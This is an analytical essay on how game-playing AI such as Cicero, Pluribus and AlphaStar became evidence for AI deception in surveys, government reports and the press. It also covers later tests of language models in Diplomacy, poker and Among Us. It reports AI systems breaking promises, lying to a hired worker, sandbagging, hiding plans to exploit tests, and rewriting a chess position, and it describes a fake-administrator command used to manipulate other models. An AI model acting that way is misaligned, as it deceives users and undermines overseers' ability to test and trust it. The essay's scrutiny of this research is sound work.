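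Even so, the post calls the idea that Cicero only changed its mind "absurd" as an account of deception, because Cicero's words and moves together misled other players whatever its plan was at each moment. It also notes that Cicero never warned anyone when its plan changed, and such a warning separates a decent change of mind from a betrayal. A better standard would require players to mean their promises when they make them and to tell the other player if their plans change. Cicero also fails this standard, which researchers can test with game records without having to prove premeditation.

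More broadly, the post argues that treating all deception as equally bad gives companies a reason to hide harmless cases. It says Meta probably described Cicero's betrayals as changes of mind because admitting to deception would have looked terrible, and it calls the euphemism worse than the behaviour. The post gives no direct evidence of Meta's motives, and Meta itself published the transcripts that Park and colleagues used against the company.

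### What the survey asked for

How broadly the survey defines deception matters most in its proposals for regulation. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, bans those at the "unacceptable" level and puts special requirements on those at the "high" level. Park and colleagues want regulators to treat any system capable of deception, including narrow systems, as high or unacceptable risk by default. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess and document the risks, keep logs, report incidents, allow human oversight, maintain backup systems and protect their systems from theft.

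The survey describes Pluribus as capable of deception, so a student who built a poker program would face these requirements, or even a ban, while a program that gave dangerous medical advice by mistake wouldn't qualify as deceptive. Basing the rule partly on what a program can do outside its game would avoid this.

The other proposals depend less on the games:

- Companies should tell customers when they're dealing with a chatbot, and should clearly mark images and videos made by AI.
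- Developers should delay releasing a system until reliable tests show that it's trustworthy, and then release it gradually. The published version adds legal liability for developers who don't comply with safety testing requirements.
- Governments should fund research on detecting deception, for instance by checking whether a model's answers are consistent or whether its internal signals mark a statement as false while it presents the statement as true.
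- Researchers should look for ways to make models say what they internally represent as true. Park and colleagues warn that simply making a model better informed could help it deceive, because it would also understand its targets better.

Park and colleagues also want oversight of research, and they use Cicero as an example. An ethics board could have asked whether Diplomacy was the right game for studying cooperation, and Meta might then have chosen a purely collaborative one. But a game in which everyone wants the same result can't test whether a program knows whom to trust. In the preprint, they wrote that such research "should be subject to oversight". In the published version, they say only that some forms of oversight "may be important".

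Both versions of the survey accuse Meta of persuading the journal *Science* to publish a "falsehood", the claim that Meta had built Cicero to be honest. The accusation is too strong, since Meta did try to make Cicero write messages that matched its own plans, and mostly succeeded.

### How the press reported it

The revisions for *Patterns* mostly softened the language about Cicero. The preprint said that Cicero told "bald-faced lies" and beat human experts, while Park and colleagues now wrote of "outright falsehoods" and said it "excelled" relative to human players. Park used stronger language in a statement released with the article, saying that Meta's AI "had learned to be a master of deception" and that Meta had failed to train it "to win honestly". The phrase "master of deception" hardly conveys the definition's main qualification, that deception in this sense needs no beliefs or intentions.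 The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #20* had included that qualification when the preprint came out.

The New York Post's *Meta's AI system 'Cicero' learning how to lie, deceive humans* put the phrase in its opening sentence and reported that, according to Park, Cicero "got ahead by lying". The headline's present tense suggests that Cicero was still learning a year and a half after its league games. Live Science's *Master of deception* covered all three systems, but its introduction attributed the deception in games to large language models. AlphaStar and Pluribus aren't language models, and only part of Cicero is. The article also called the behaviour "cheating at games", although the rules allow bluffs, feints and broken promises.

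The Daily Star's *Is AI already deceiving us?* (2024) opened by saying that current AI systems were "designed to be honest" but had developed a skill for deception. Of the three game programs, this was true only of Cicero, and only partly. A reader would believe that AI systems in general were escaping their designers' control. The survey drew that conclusion about the future, not about the games.

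Devlin (2024) summarised the survey more closely in the Guardian article *Is AI lying to me?*, mentioning double-crossing, bluffing, pretending to be human and changing behaviour in mock safety tests. She credited the analysis to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and MIT News repeated the attribution, but Park was the only one of the five authors at MIT. Readers might have wanted to know that most of the others worked at or with the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI.

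Meta told the news agency AFP that Cicero was purely a research project, that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the research in its products. That is a fair answer to fears about Cicero itself, but it doesn't address Park's original complaint that Meta was wrong to call Cicero honest.

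## How later risk papers and official reports cited the systems

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers and governments published long documents about how AI could cause catastrophes. A few cited the papers on Cicero or Pluribus directly. More cited Park and colleagues' survey of AI deception, so a reader must follow two references to trace a general claim about AI back to a game.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is the earliest of these documents and came out in June 2023, two months before the survey. It discusses Cicero alongside Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to pass emissions tests, and Lyndon Johnson, who said shortly before the Vietnam War escalated that he wouldn't send Americans to fight in Asia. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023 for an international summit on AI safety, cites the survey in a note on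 manipulation. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024, cites both the survey and the Pluribus paper.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues criticise the methods of research on deceptive AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) rates the danger of building programs that deceive.

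The table covers the passages in each document about deception, manipulation, loss of control and skill at games.

| Document | System named | Claim | Source cited | Mentions Meta's attempt to make Cicero honest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, June 2023 | Cicero | AI systems have already learned to deceive | Cicero paper | No |
| Park and colleagues, August 2023 | All three | AI systems have already learned to deceive | Original papers, transcripts, a news article | Yes, as a failure |
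| UK government, October 2023 | None | AI may become better than people at manipulation | Park survey | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, *Science* version, May 2024 | None, but the Pluribus paper is in the references | AI has surpassed people at some games; AI is getting better at social manipulation | Pluribus paper for games, Park survey for manipulation | No |
| Summerfield and colleagues, July 2025 | None | Apparent deception may be ordinary error | Park survey | No |
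| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | None | Evidence of deceptive capabilities is growing | Tests of AI models | No |
| *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, April 2026 | Cicero | Building such a program carries moderate risk | Cicero paper | No |

Only Park and colleagues mention that Meta tried to make Cicero honest. Readers who don't know about the attempt can't weigh two points that support opposite conclusions. Deception is more worrying in a program whose designers tried to prevent it than in one that nobody tried to restrain. But Cicero's messages usually matched its plans, which makes it a less striking example of deception.

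### How the claim about Cicero changed

In their original paper, Meta's researchers called Cicero "largely honest and helpful". They also said they had added a filter to stop it from giving away its plans.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside cite that paper for nearly the opposite claim. They write that winning at Diplomacy often involves backstabbing, and that Cicero therefore "learned to deceive other players", for example by leaving its plans out of messages to supposed allies. Cicero did leave things out, but "learned" is doubtful because engineers built the filter that caused this, and winning or losing never shaped how the language model wrote. They also write that deception can be crucial to Cicero's goal of winning, but Meta never tested whether it was.

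They then move from Cicero to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until its developers stop watching or can no longer stop it. Cicero is weak support for this step because its developers could at any time read the plans it hid from rival players.

Their account of OpenAI's simulated robot hand also changed a detail. The hand fooled the people watching through a camera into believing that it had grasped a ball, but they describe it as tricking the camera itself.

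Hendrycks also co-wrote the August survey, which described Cicero as "an expert liar" that planned a betrayal in advance. This was a much stronger claim, but Park and colleagues had new evidence from reading transcripts of Cicero's games. The transcripts clearly show that Cicero broke promises, but much less clearly that it planned to.

A popular article in The Conversation, *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, then extended the claim to future products. It called the view that game-playing programs are benign "short-sighted", because the capabilities developed for them could contribute to other deceptive products. This is a prediction about what people will build, and it could be right.

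The UK government's paper doesn't name Cicero. It cites the survey in a sentence about disinformation campaigns, which predicts that AI systems will learn from millions of interactions and get better at manipulating people, "possibly even becoming better than humans at this". The survey discusses election tampering, so it is a reasonable reference for the general worry. But Cicero is poor evidence for the prediction, because it was less persuasive than people and didn't learn from the results of its conversations.

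Bengio and colleagues cite the survey, together with a review of agents built on language models, for the claim that AI is making progress in "hacking, social manipulation, and strategic planning". The claim may well be true, but the survey can't establish progress because it collects examples and doesn't measure whether newer systems do better than older ones.

Between November 2022 and May 2024, a statement about one program playing one board game became a statement about AI in general. No single step was outrageous, since each writer had a somewhat different point to make and used the nearest available reference. But along the way they left out the limits of the original result, including the fact that Cicero could only play Diplomacy.

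*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* draws on Meta's paper and describes more accurately how Cicero worked. It attributes the deception to the filter that withheld messages revealing hostile plans. But it also describes Cicero as presenting cooperative dialogue while carrying out a contradictory plan, which is too simple because the filter removed only some of the revealing messages and Cicero could change its plan after writing a message.

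The risk rating distinguishes more carefully between what other people could do with the research and what Cicero could do. It says that the method of training a program to withhold information could extend to any kind of conversation, but that Cicero itself would need substantial re-engineering to work outside Diplomacy.

Wongkamjan and colleagues, citing Cicero after 2023, describe it simply as an agent trained to play at a human level, whereas others presented it as a deceiver. They use its estimates of who will win to catch people lying.

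### What happened to Pluribus and AlphaStar

Bengio and colleagues cite Brown and Sandholm's paper on Pluribus, along with papers on Deep Blue and the protein-folding program AlphaFold, to show that AI has already surpassed people in some narrow areas. They see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level in other areas.

Pluribus supports Bengio and colleagues' claim that human level is not a natural barrier better than it supports claims about deception. It beat elite professionals in a controlled test, and citing that result doesn't require deciding whether a bet counts as a lie. The result doesn't show that AI will also surpass humans in general abilities, which is a stronger claim than theirs.

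AlphaStar appears only in the survey, perhaps because it is less useful as evidence for either argument. It ended up below the best human players, so it is a poor example of superhuman skill, and the evidence for its feints is one news article.

### Repeated citations of the same evidence

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also cite the survey. None of these citations adds a new observation of Cicero, so their number can make the case look stronger than it is.

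Suppose a reader gives some claim about AI deception a 10% chance of being true, and the Cicero transcripts are twice as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Reading the transcripts should raise the reader's estimate to about 18%. If the reader meets the same transcripts in four documents and counts them as new evidence each time, the estimate rises to 64%. These numbers are invented, but the mistake is easy to make when a document cites a survey without showing the survey's examples.

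The people involved overlap as well. Hendrycks worked on both the June overview and the August survey. Yoshua Bengio, the first author of the *Science* article, was on the panel that commented on the UK government's paper. Aidan O'Gara, another author of the survey, wrote the study of lying language models that the UK government cites. This overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't make anyone wrong, but it means the documents don't come from separate groups of researchers who reached the same conclusion independently.

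### The move to general-purpose models

General-purpose models replaced the game systems as evidence, a change that started before 2024. Park and colleagues already divided their examples between systems built for one use and general-purpose language models. Two months later, the UK government left "powerful narrow AI" such as AlphaGo out of its paper. The government's companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), uses the same definition of frontier AI, which covers only highly capable general-purpose models.

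The government's evidence on manipulation therefore came from language models:

- A companion chatbot based on GPT-3 quickly built trust and intimacy with its users.
- Language models tended to answer as though they shared the user's views, and larger models did this more.
- In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara's text-based game of murder and accusation, models could keep up a coherent lie, and larger ones lied more persuasively.
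- In an online study of 1,500 people, those who wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated model moved towards the model's opinion.

None of these shows a model misleading its own developers, which a loss of control through deception would probably require. They are still more relevant than Cicero to a paper about products that millions of people use.

Official assessments of the danger changed over the next two years as evidence on general-purpose models grew. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found broad agreement among experts that current general-purpose systems weren't capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described "some modest growth" in the relevant capabilities. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited growing experimental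 evidence of deceptive capabilities. Some models could tell a test from real use. Others exploited flaws in tests and learned to hide their plans to exploit them.

This evidence is much more relevant to the worry than the games are, because it concerns what a model does to the people testing it. But the 2026 report concludes that there isn't enough evidence to tell whether today's capabilities and tendencies would lead to a risk of losing control.

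Better evidence only partly explains the games' absence. The 2025 report defines loss of control as *general-purpose* systems operating outside anyone's control, so Cicero couldn't have counted, however it behaved. The games' absence from an official report is therefore weak evidence that its writers examined them and found them unconvincing.

Research on deception in games still cites Cicero. *Four Bridges* (2026), which measures how prone AI systems are to deceive in a multiplayer game, credits Cicero with human-level play, then qualifies this by citing the survey by Park and colleagues that made Cicero famous for lying. It lists Cicero near experiments with language models in social games such as Werewolf and *Among Us*. The survey has become a general reference on deception by language models, and *Four Bridges* also cites it on sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with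 them to please them, and on models that game their evaluations.

### The criticism of anecdotes

By 2025, some researchers thought the newer evidence also had problems. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined research on "scheming", where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

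Those attempts seemed to succeed at first. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted many of the signs, and that Nim mostly strung signs together until he got food or a tickle. Researchers had picked out the most impressive moments without asking how often they would occur by chance.

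Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in research on scheming: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in language that implies human beliefs and desires. They say they want better evidence because the risk should be taken seriously, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future models.

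Their main anecdote is the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, which Park and colleagues also use. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested hiring someone through TaskRabbit, and did so on the model's behalf because GPT-4 couldn't browse the web. The prompts and full transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether anyone encouraged GPT-4 to lie.

They also quote a caution from Apollo Research, which reported GPT-4's insider trading in 2023. Apollo wrote that it had studied a single example and regarded it as an "existence proof", without drawing conclusions about how often such behaviour would happen in practice. Later writers can easily omit a caution like this when they cite the result, much as they omitted the limits on Cicero. Bengio and colleagues were careful to cite Apollo's report as an example of tests that only check for dangerous abilities in specific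 settings.

The complaint about controls is clearest in research on "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse than it can. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues note that a model simply following instructions would be expected to do the same. They suggest testing whether a model also wavers between conflicting instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend.

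### Whether the criticism applies to the games

Summerfield and colleagues don't name AlphaStar, Pluribus or Cicero. They cite Park and colleagues' survey once, when they suggest that reports of deceptive language models may only show inadvertent factual errors. That objection doesn't fit the survey's account of Cicero, because the survey explicitly excludes falsehoods that a system produces by accident, and attacking a player after promising support isn't a factual error.

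The complaint about anecdotes applies much better. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in Meta's league. If one in 200 looked like an outright lie because of ordinary language-model errors, that would be about 26 messages, more than enough examples for a survey. So a few striking transcripts can't show whether Cicero deceived people unusually often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* took roughly the approach to Cicero that Terrace had taken to Nim, counting Cicero's broken promises and comparing them with people's.

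AlphaStar's apparent feints may just have been changes of target. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a chess study in which it is similarly hard to tell deception from ordinary play. Language models in that study played against a strong chess program, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, tried to rewrite the position in 74% of its games. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacking. They reasoned that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it may just have played badly.

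The objection that models merely follow instructions is weaker for the game-playing systems. Pluribus learned to bluff without instructions or human games to copy, so there is little doubt that it can bluff in poker and tends to do so. It is less clear whether this is evidence about other systems.

Deception is also easier to study in Cicero than in a language model. Summerfield and colleagues think that a system deceives only if it gives false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the truth. Researchers often look for that picture in a language model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Cicero's intent is a list of orders that a researcher can compare with each message. By this stricter standard, a false statement about its current orders could count as deception. Leaving an attack out of a message would not count, although the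 June 2023 overview used that as its example.

### Replies to the criticism

Summerfield and colleagues respond to several objections they expect from other researchers, including that a single case is enough when the concern is the worst that could happen. They reply that when a tennis player calls a good serve out, nobody can tell cheating from a mistake without knowing whether the player does it repeatedly. This is a good answer about tendencies, but a single clear case can still prove that a system can do something.

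Another objection is that AI models improve, unlike chimpanzees. They accept that their comparison fails on this point. When new models arrive every few months, insisting on every possible control could delay a result until it no longer matters. They think the field puts too much weight on speed, but agree that researchers should sometimes publish early.

A third argument is that scheming could be so harmful that people should act on weak evidence. They reply that judging evidence by how frightening its implications are leads to bias, and that unreliable research would damage the whole field's credibility. Both sides can be right, because a person can think scheming is improbable and still want expensive precautions against it.

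Bengio and colleagues had already given another reason to take isolated demonstrations seriously. They argue that tests can reveal dangerous abilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", since a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one. They therefore want developers to show that their systems are safe, and want large safety margins in the meantime. Their argument is strong when applied to general-purpose models, whose abilities nobody can list in full, but much weaker when applied to Cicero, which could only send orders and messages in a board game.

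## What general-purpose models later showed in the same games

In November 2022, Lawrence Chan predicted that someone would replace Cicero's "dongles", its many special parts, with a more general model "in the next year or two". Later experiments can test that forecast. The sceptics of 2019 and 2022 were right that AlphaStar and Cicero were narrow. But if a model that wasn't built for any particular game can learn to play poker and Diplomacy well, the specialised programs were better early signs of what general systems would do than the sceptics thought.

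### Diplomacy without special training

Chan's two-year window ended in November 2024. Four months earlier, *Richelieu* (2024) had introduced a Diplomacy agent built on language models and tested it against other programs, including Cicero. However, this agent also needed more than a language model, since it improved through self-play and relied on several added modules.

The first models to play without such training appeared in June 2025. Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes a project by Alex Duffy in which 18 language models took turns playing the seven countries, each sending up to five messages per round of negotiation. Its headline claim was that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray", though "learned" is misleading because nobody trained the models on the game.

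In August, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) reported a controlled test in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model with 24 billion parameters. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games stopped after 1925. A model's score was the number of years it survived plus the supply centres it held at the end, plus one point for each year it won early. If years count from 1900, as the published scores suggest, a model that survives to 1925 with five centres gets 30 points, and one that wins in 1920 with 18 centres gets 48.

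OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 12 models with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 40.6. Google's small Gemma model scored lowest with 29.4. The top six scores were within about three points of one another, roughly the margin of error on each. Scores broadly followed the models' ratings (a correlation of 0.65) on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better.

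These are respectable results for models that weren't built to play Diplomacy, but the conditions were easy. The opponents were weak, and France is a strong country to play. The software also listed every legal move for the models and identified the nearest enemy units. Even so, the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders.

Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Models tended to leave their units in place, so Duffy and colleagues wrote more aggressive prompts, one of which told the model that holding still meant a "0% WIN RATE". With those prompts, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three. The prompts now provided some of the hand-made structure that critics had noticed in Cicero.

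No humans played in these games, and no known test shows a general-purpose model matching Cicero's results against people. *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players*, a prediction-market question modelled on Cicero's 40 games, requires only an above-average score by 2028, and traders gave this a 56% chance in late 2025. Chan was right about the direction but too early. A general model could complete a full game without special training about half a year after his deadline, but it is still unknown whether one can play as well as Cicero.

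### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues also checked how often four of the models kept their promises over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the promises that France made, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises per game and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%.

| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
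| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

These rates can't be compared directly with Cicero's much lower one. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* counted broken commitments as a share of all messages, most of which contain no promise, while Duffy and colleagues counted them as a share of promises.

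Duffy and colleagues think the pattern in the table suggests an "emergent understanding of strategic cost", since models mostly kept the promises that required them to give up little. But incompetence would produce much the same pattern. Keeping a promise to support an ally requires a correct support order, and the models seldom gave support orders and often got them wrong. A model that rarely moves can easily keep a promise to stay neutral, and with the early prompts Mistral-Small held still in 58.9% of its orders.

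The two left-hand columns are better evidence of betrayal, because a model usually has to do something hostile to break a promise of peace. Playing the same country under the same rules, Kimi-K2 broke about half of its promises not to attack, and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke about a fifth. But these rates come from only eight games per model, and when Duffy and colleagues ran three judges on 50 messages, they agreed only moderately.

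The best-known claims about lying concern two models outside this test. In a launch note on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, the project's makers wrote that o3 had become a "master manipulator", while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone—even when losing". They gave no rates for either. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when the models couldn't talk and by 0.65 when they could. These gaps are too uncertain to show that talking hurt o3, but they don't show that it helped either. Talking should have helped if o3 owed its success to manipulation.

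Another experiment tested how well models could persuade each other. Every other country was hostile to Turkey, and the model playing Turkey had one round of talks to improve relations, using a method the researchers chose. Lies worked 11% of the time, and both lies and apologies did better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator command ordering the recipient to reply "Yes, my liege" worked 31% of the time. The models lied on instruction, so the experiment tested their skill at lying rather than their willingness to lie. Every target was a copy of Mistral-Small, and a person would probably not obey the fake command.

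### Poker

The poker results are easier to interpret because every model faced the same very strong opponent. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against a specialised program that approximates a Nash equilibrium, and corrected the results for luck. Two months later, in *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models against the same program, with and without rules written by poker experts. The rules covered about 60 betting sequences and 23 classes of hand. Software selected the rules that applied to each decision and narrowed the model's options.

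| Player | Big blinds won per hundred hands | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | Provost and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 | Provost and colleagues |
| A program that always folds | −64.6 | Provost and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | Provost and colleagues |
| Slumbot, a 2018 champion program | −19.4 | Provost and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 | Provost and colleagues |
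| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | −13.2 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −5.7 | Li and colleagues |

GPT-4 lost more money at poker than it would have by folding every hand. About three years later, GPT-5.5 lost a tenth as much as GPT-4 had, and adding the expert rules cut its losses by more than half. The rules helped Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by similar proportions. This fits Koen Holtman's view of Cicero, that hand-built structure and a capable general model can each supply what the other lacks. But the models also improved greatly without the rules, as Gwern Branwen would have predicted.

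Every model still lost, and no humans took part, so the figures don't show how any of them would do against the professionals Pluribus beat. Using a general-purpose model to play poker is also expensive. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands took 636 hours and cost $1,915, or about eight minutes and 38 cents per hand. Computing Pluribus's whole blueprint strategy cost about $144.

The models were weakest at the skill for which Park and colleagues had cited Pluribus. Pluribus balanced its bets across every hand it might hold, but Provost and colleagues found that language models seem to base their bets only on the hand they hold. When an opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best hands, so a clever opponent would know to fold. It also misread about 2% of its own hands. Li and colleagues relay a worse case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours and reasoned as if it had a king,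 a queen and no pair.

The general-purpose models may be weaker than they appear in the table. A good human player would exploit predictable play, but the specialised program doesn't, because it doesn't adapt to its opponents.

Tournaments between language models show only which model plays best. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that o3 won a five-day event among nine chatbots, most of which struggled with bluffing and basic maths. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* ranks 17 models over 20,000 hands at tables of ten. A model that bluffs badly may just be bad at poker, so none of this is evidence that language models are reluctant to deceive.

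### Werewolf and Among Us

In social-deduction games, a few players have a secret role and must lie about it to win. Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle added one such game, Werewolf, to their Game Arena in February 2026, along with a poker tournament for eight models. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf. Models play both the villagers and the werewolves hidden among them, so a high rank could come from lying well, catching liars, or both.

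More of the research on lying has used Among Us. As *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, most players are Crewmates who do simple tasks around a map, while a few Impostors try to kill them without being caught. Between rounds of this, everyone meets to discuss who seems suspicious and votes on whom to throw out. The research versions are played entirely in text.

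*Lies We Can See* (2026) summarises two findings from such games. In 2025, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso detected deception from the model's internal activity instead of its words. In 2026, Milkowski and Weninger found that the models deceived mostly by equivocating and much less often by lying outright. Cicero's filters had favoured a similar kind of evasion. *Lies We Can See* moves the game into a three-dimensional world, where agents can mislead with their movements as well as their words. AlphaStar may have misled in a somewhat similar way with its feints.

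The clearest evidence about models' willingness to lie comes from how researchers built the test data for *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They collected statements from games between seven models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. They wanted examples of Crewmates lying, but Crewmates rarely lied. All 1,616 examples they used came from replaying a situation with an added instruction to state a particular falsehood. The researchers also left out statements that were misleading but not false, which Milkowski and Weninger found to be the more common kind of deception.

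### Behaviour outside the games

In all these games, the models' honesty depended heavily on the role they were playing. The same models that lied as Impostors were nearly always truthful as Crewmates. According to Every, DeepSeek's R1 changed its personality depending on which country it played in Diplomacy. A model that lies because its role requires it is following instructions, much like a person playing the same game. Its lies are therefore little reason to expect it to deceive a user who has asked for honest help, though they are some reason to expect it to deceive competently when a user asks for that.

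The reports about Claude would matter more if someone confirmed them with numbers. According to Every, the Claude models kept cooperating "even when survival required deception". If so, a habit from their general training persisted in a game that penalised it. Training a model to win such games might then also change how it behaves elsewhere, which was the worry behind comparing Cicero with gain-of-function research. These experiments couldn't test that because they didn't train the models to win.

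Kelly writes that games can give insight into how models will behave when people put them to work. Researchers could test this by checking whether the models that break the most promises in Diplomacy also mislead people most often in ordinary tasks. Until they do, a model's rate of broken promises shows only how it plays the game with a particular prompt.

### From game search to reasoning models

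One of the ideas behind the programs may have carried over beyond their games, although their skills did not. Noam Brown, who worked on Pluribus and Cicero, later joined OpenAI and helped develop o1, its first reasoning model, released in 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

Brown had already described the idea while he was at Meta. He said on the AI company Imbue's podcast that labs were making language models larger and training them for longer, but that the models still used a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Poker and Go programs got much better when they could compute for longer before acting. Their methods were "relatively domain specific", but he thought a truly general one could "unlock a lot of potential".

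Researchers already had a crude general method, which a Stanford (2026) course presents as a step between the game programs and o1. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer is chosen. This raised the score of Minerva, Google's mathematics model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts because a large vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. A hypothetical model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 20% of the time would almost always be right in a large vote, but almost always wrong if those figures were reversed.

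In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to move instantly. He had joined OpenAI wanting to give language models a similar benefit from extra time. The search procedures from games didn't carry over. AlphaGo's doesn't even work in poker, while o1 reasons in ordinary text and can do so about almost any subject.

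Self-play hasn't carried over directly either. Brown said in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that it suits two-player games like Go, but leads to "really weird behavior" if applied in the same way to something like mathematics. He also no longer believed that a program needs a separate model of the other players, like the one Cicero had, because large language models seem to develop an understanding of others on their own.

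Brown's experience with games was one of several sources for o1. Latent Space reports, without confirmation, that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was exploring extra thinking time in 2021. Brown says he expected the problem to take a long time to solve, but Sutskever persuaded him that it might not be so hard. Brown's colleague Hunter Lightman, who had spent years on language models for mathematics, became convinced when a model trained with the new method beat all of the team's specially built systems and began to detect and correct its own mistakes.

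That last result is relevant to the 2019 argument between orthonormal and Paul Christiano over whether reinforcement learning could produce real causal reasoning. Reinforcement learning helped produce o1's step-by-step reasoning, which favours Christiano's view that it could. But it started from a model already trained on a vast amount of human reasoning, so the result doesn't show that trial and error would have been enough to produce causal reasoning in AlphaStar.

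Safety researchers don't seem to have singled out search as the part of these programs that would matter most for general AI. In 2019, orthonormal came closest by stressing AlphaGo Zero's built-in search, which Christiano thought mattered less. After Cicero, one person on LessWrong asked whether the planner accounted for all of its success. Chan listed the planner among the parts he expected a general model to do without. He was partly right, since a reasoning model has no separate planner, but it does something similar in the text it generates.

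Brown remembers another reaction. He told Latent Space that "a lot of the AI safety community was really happy" with Cicero because the planner gave the model's messages a clear purpose that people could read, and that many researchers had contacted him about using the design for safety. This is his own recollection, and the public comments from 2022 were much less friendly, though Holtman valued Cicero's readable parts. The people Brown describes saw the planner as a way to control a language model, which is different from predicting that extra thinking time would make language models much more capable.

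By 2026, Brown was arguing that this extra computation matters for safety. In a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he said that a single benchmark score doesn't show how much a model improves when it can think for longer, and that safety frameworks should account for this. A laboratory that tests a model with little computation could miss a dangerous ability that the model would have with more.
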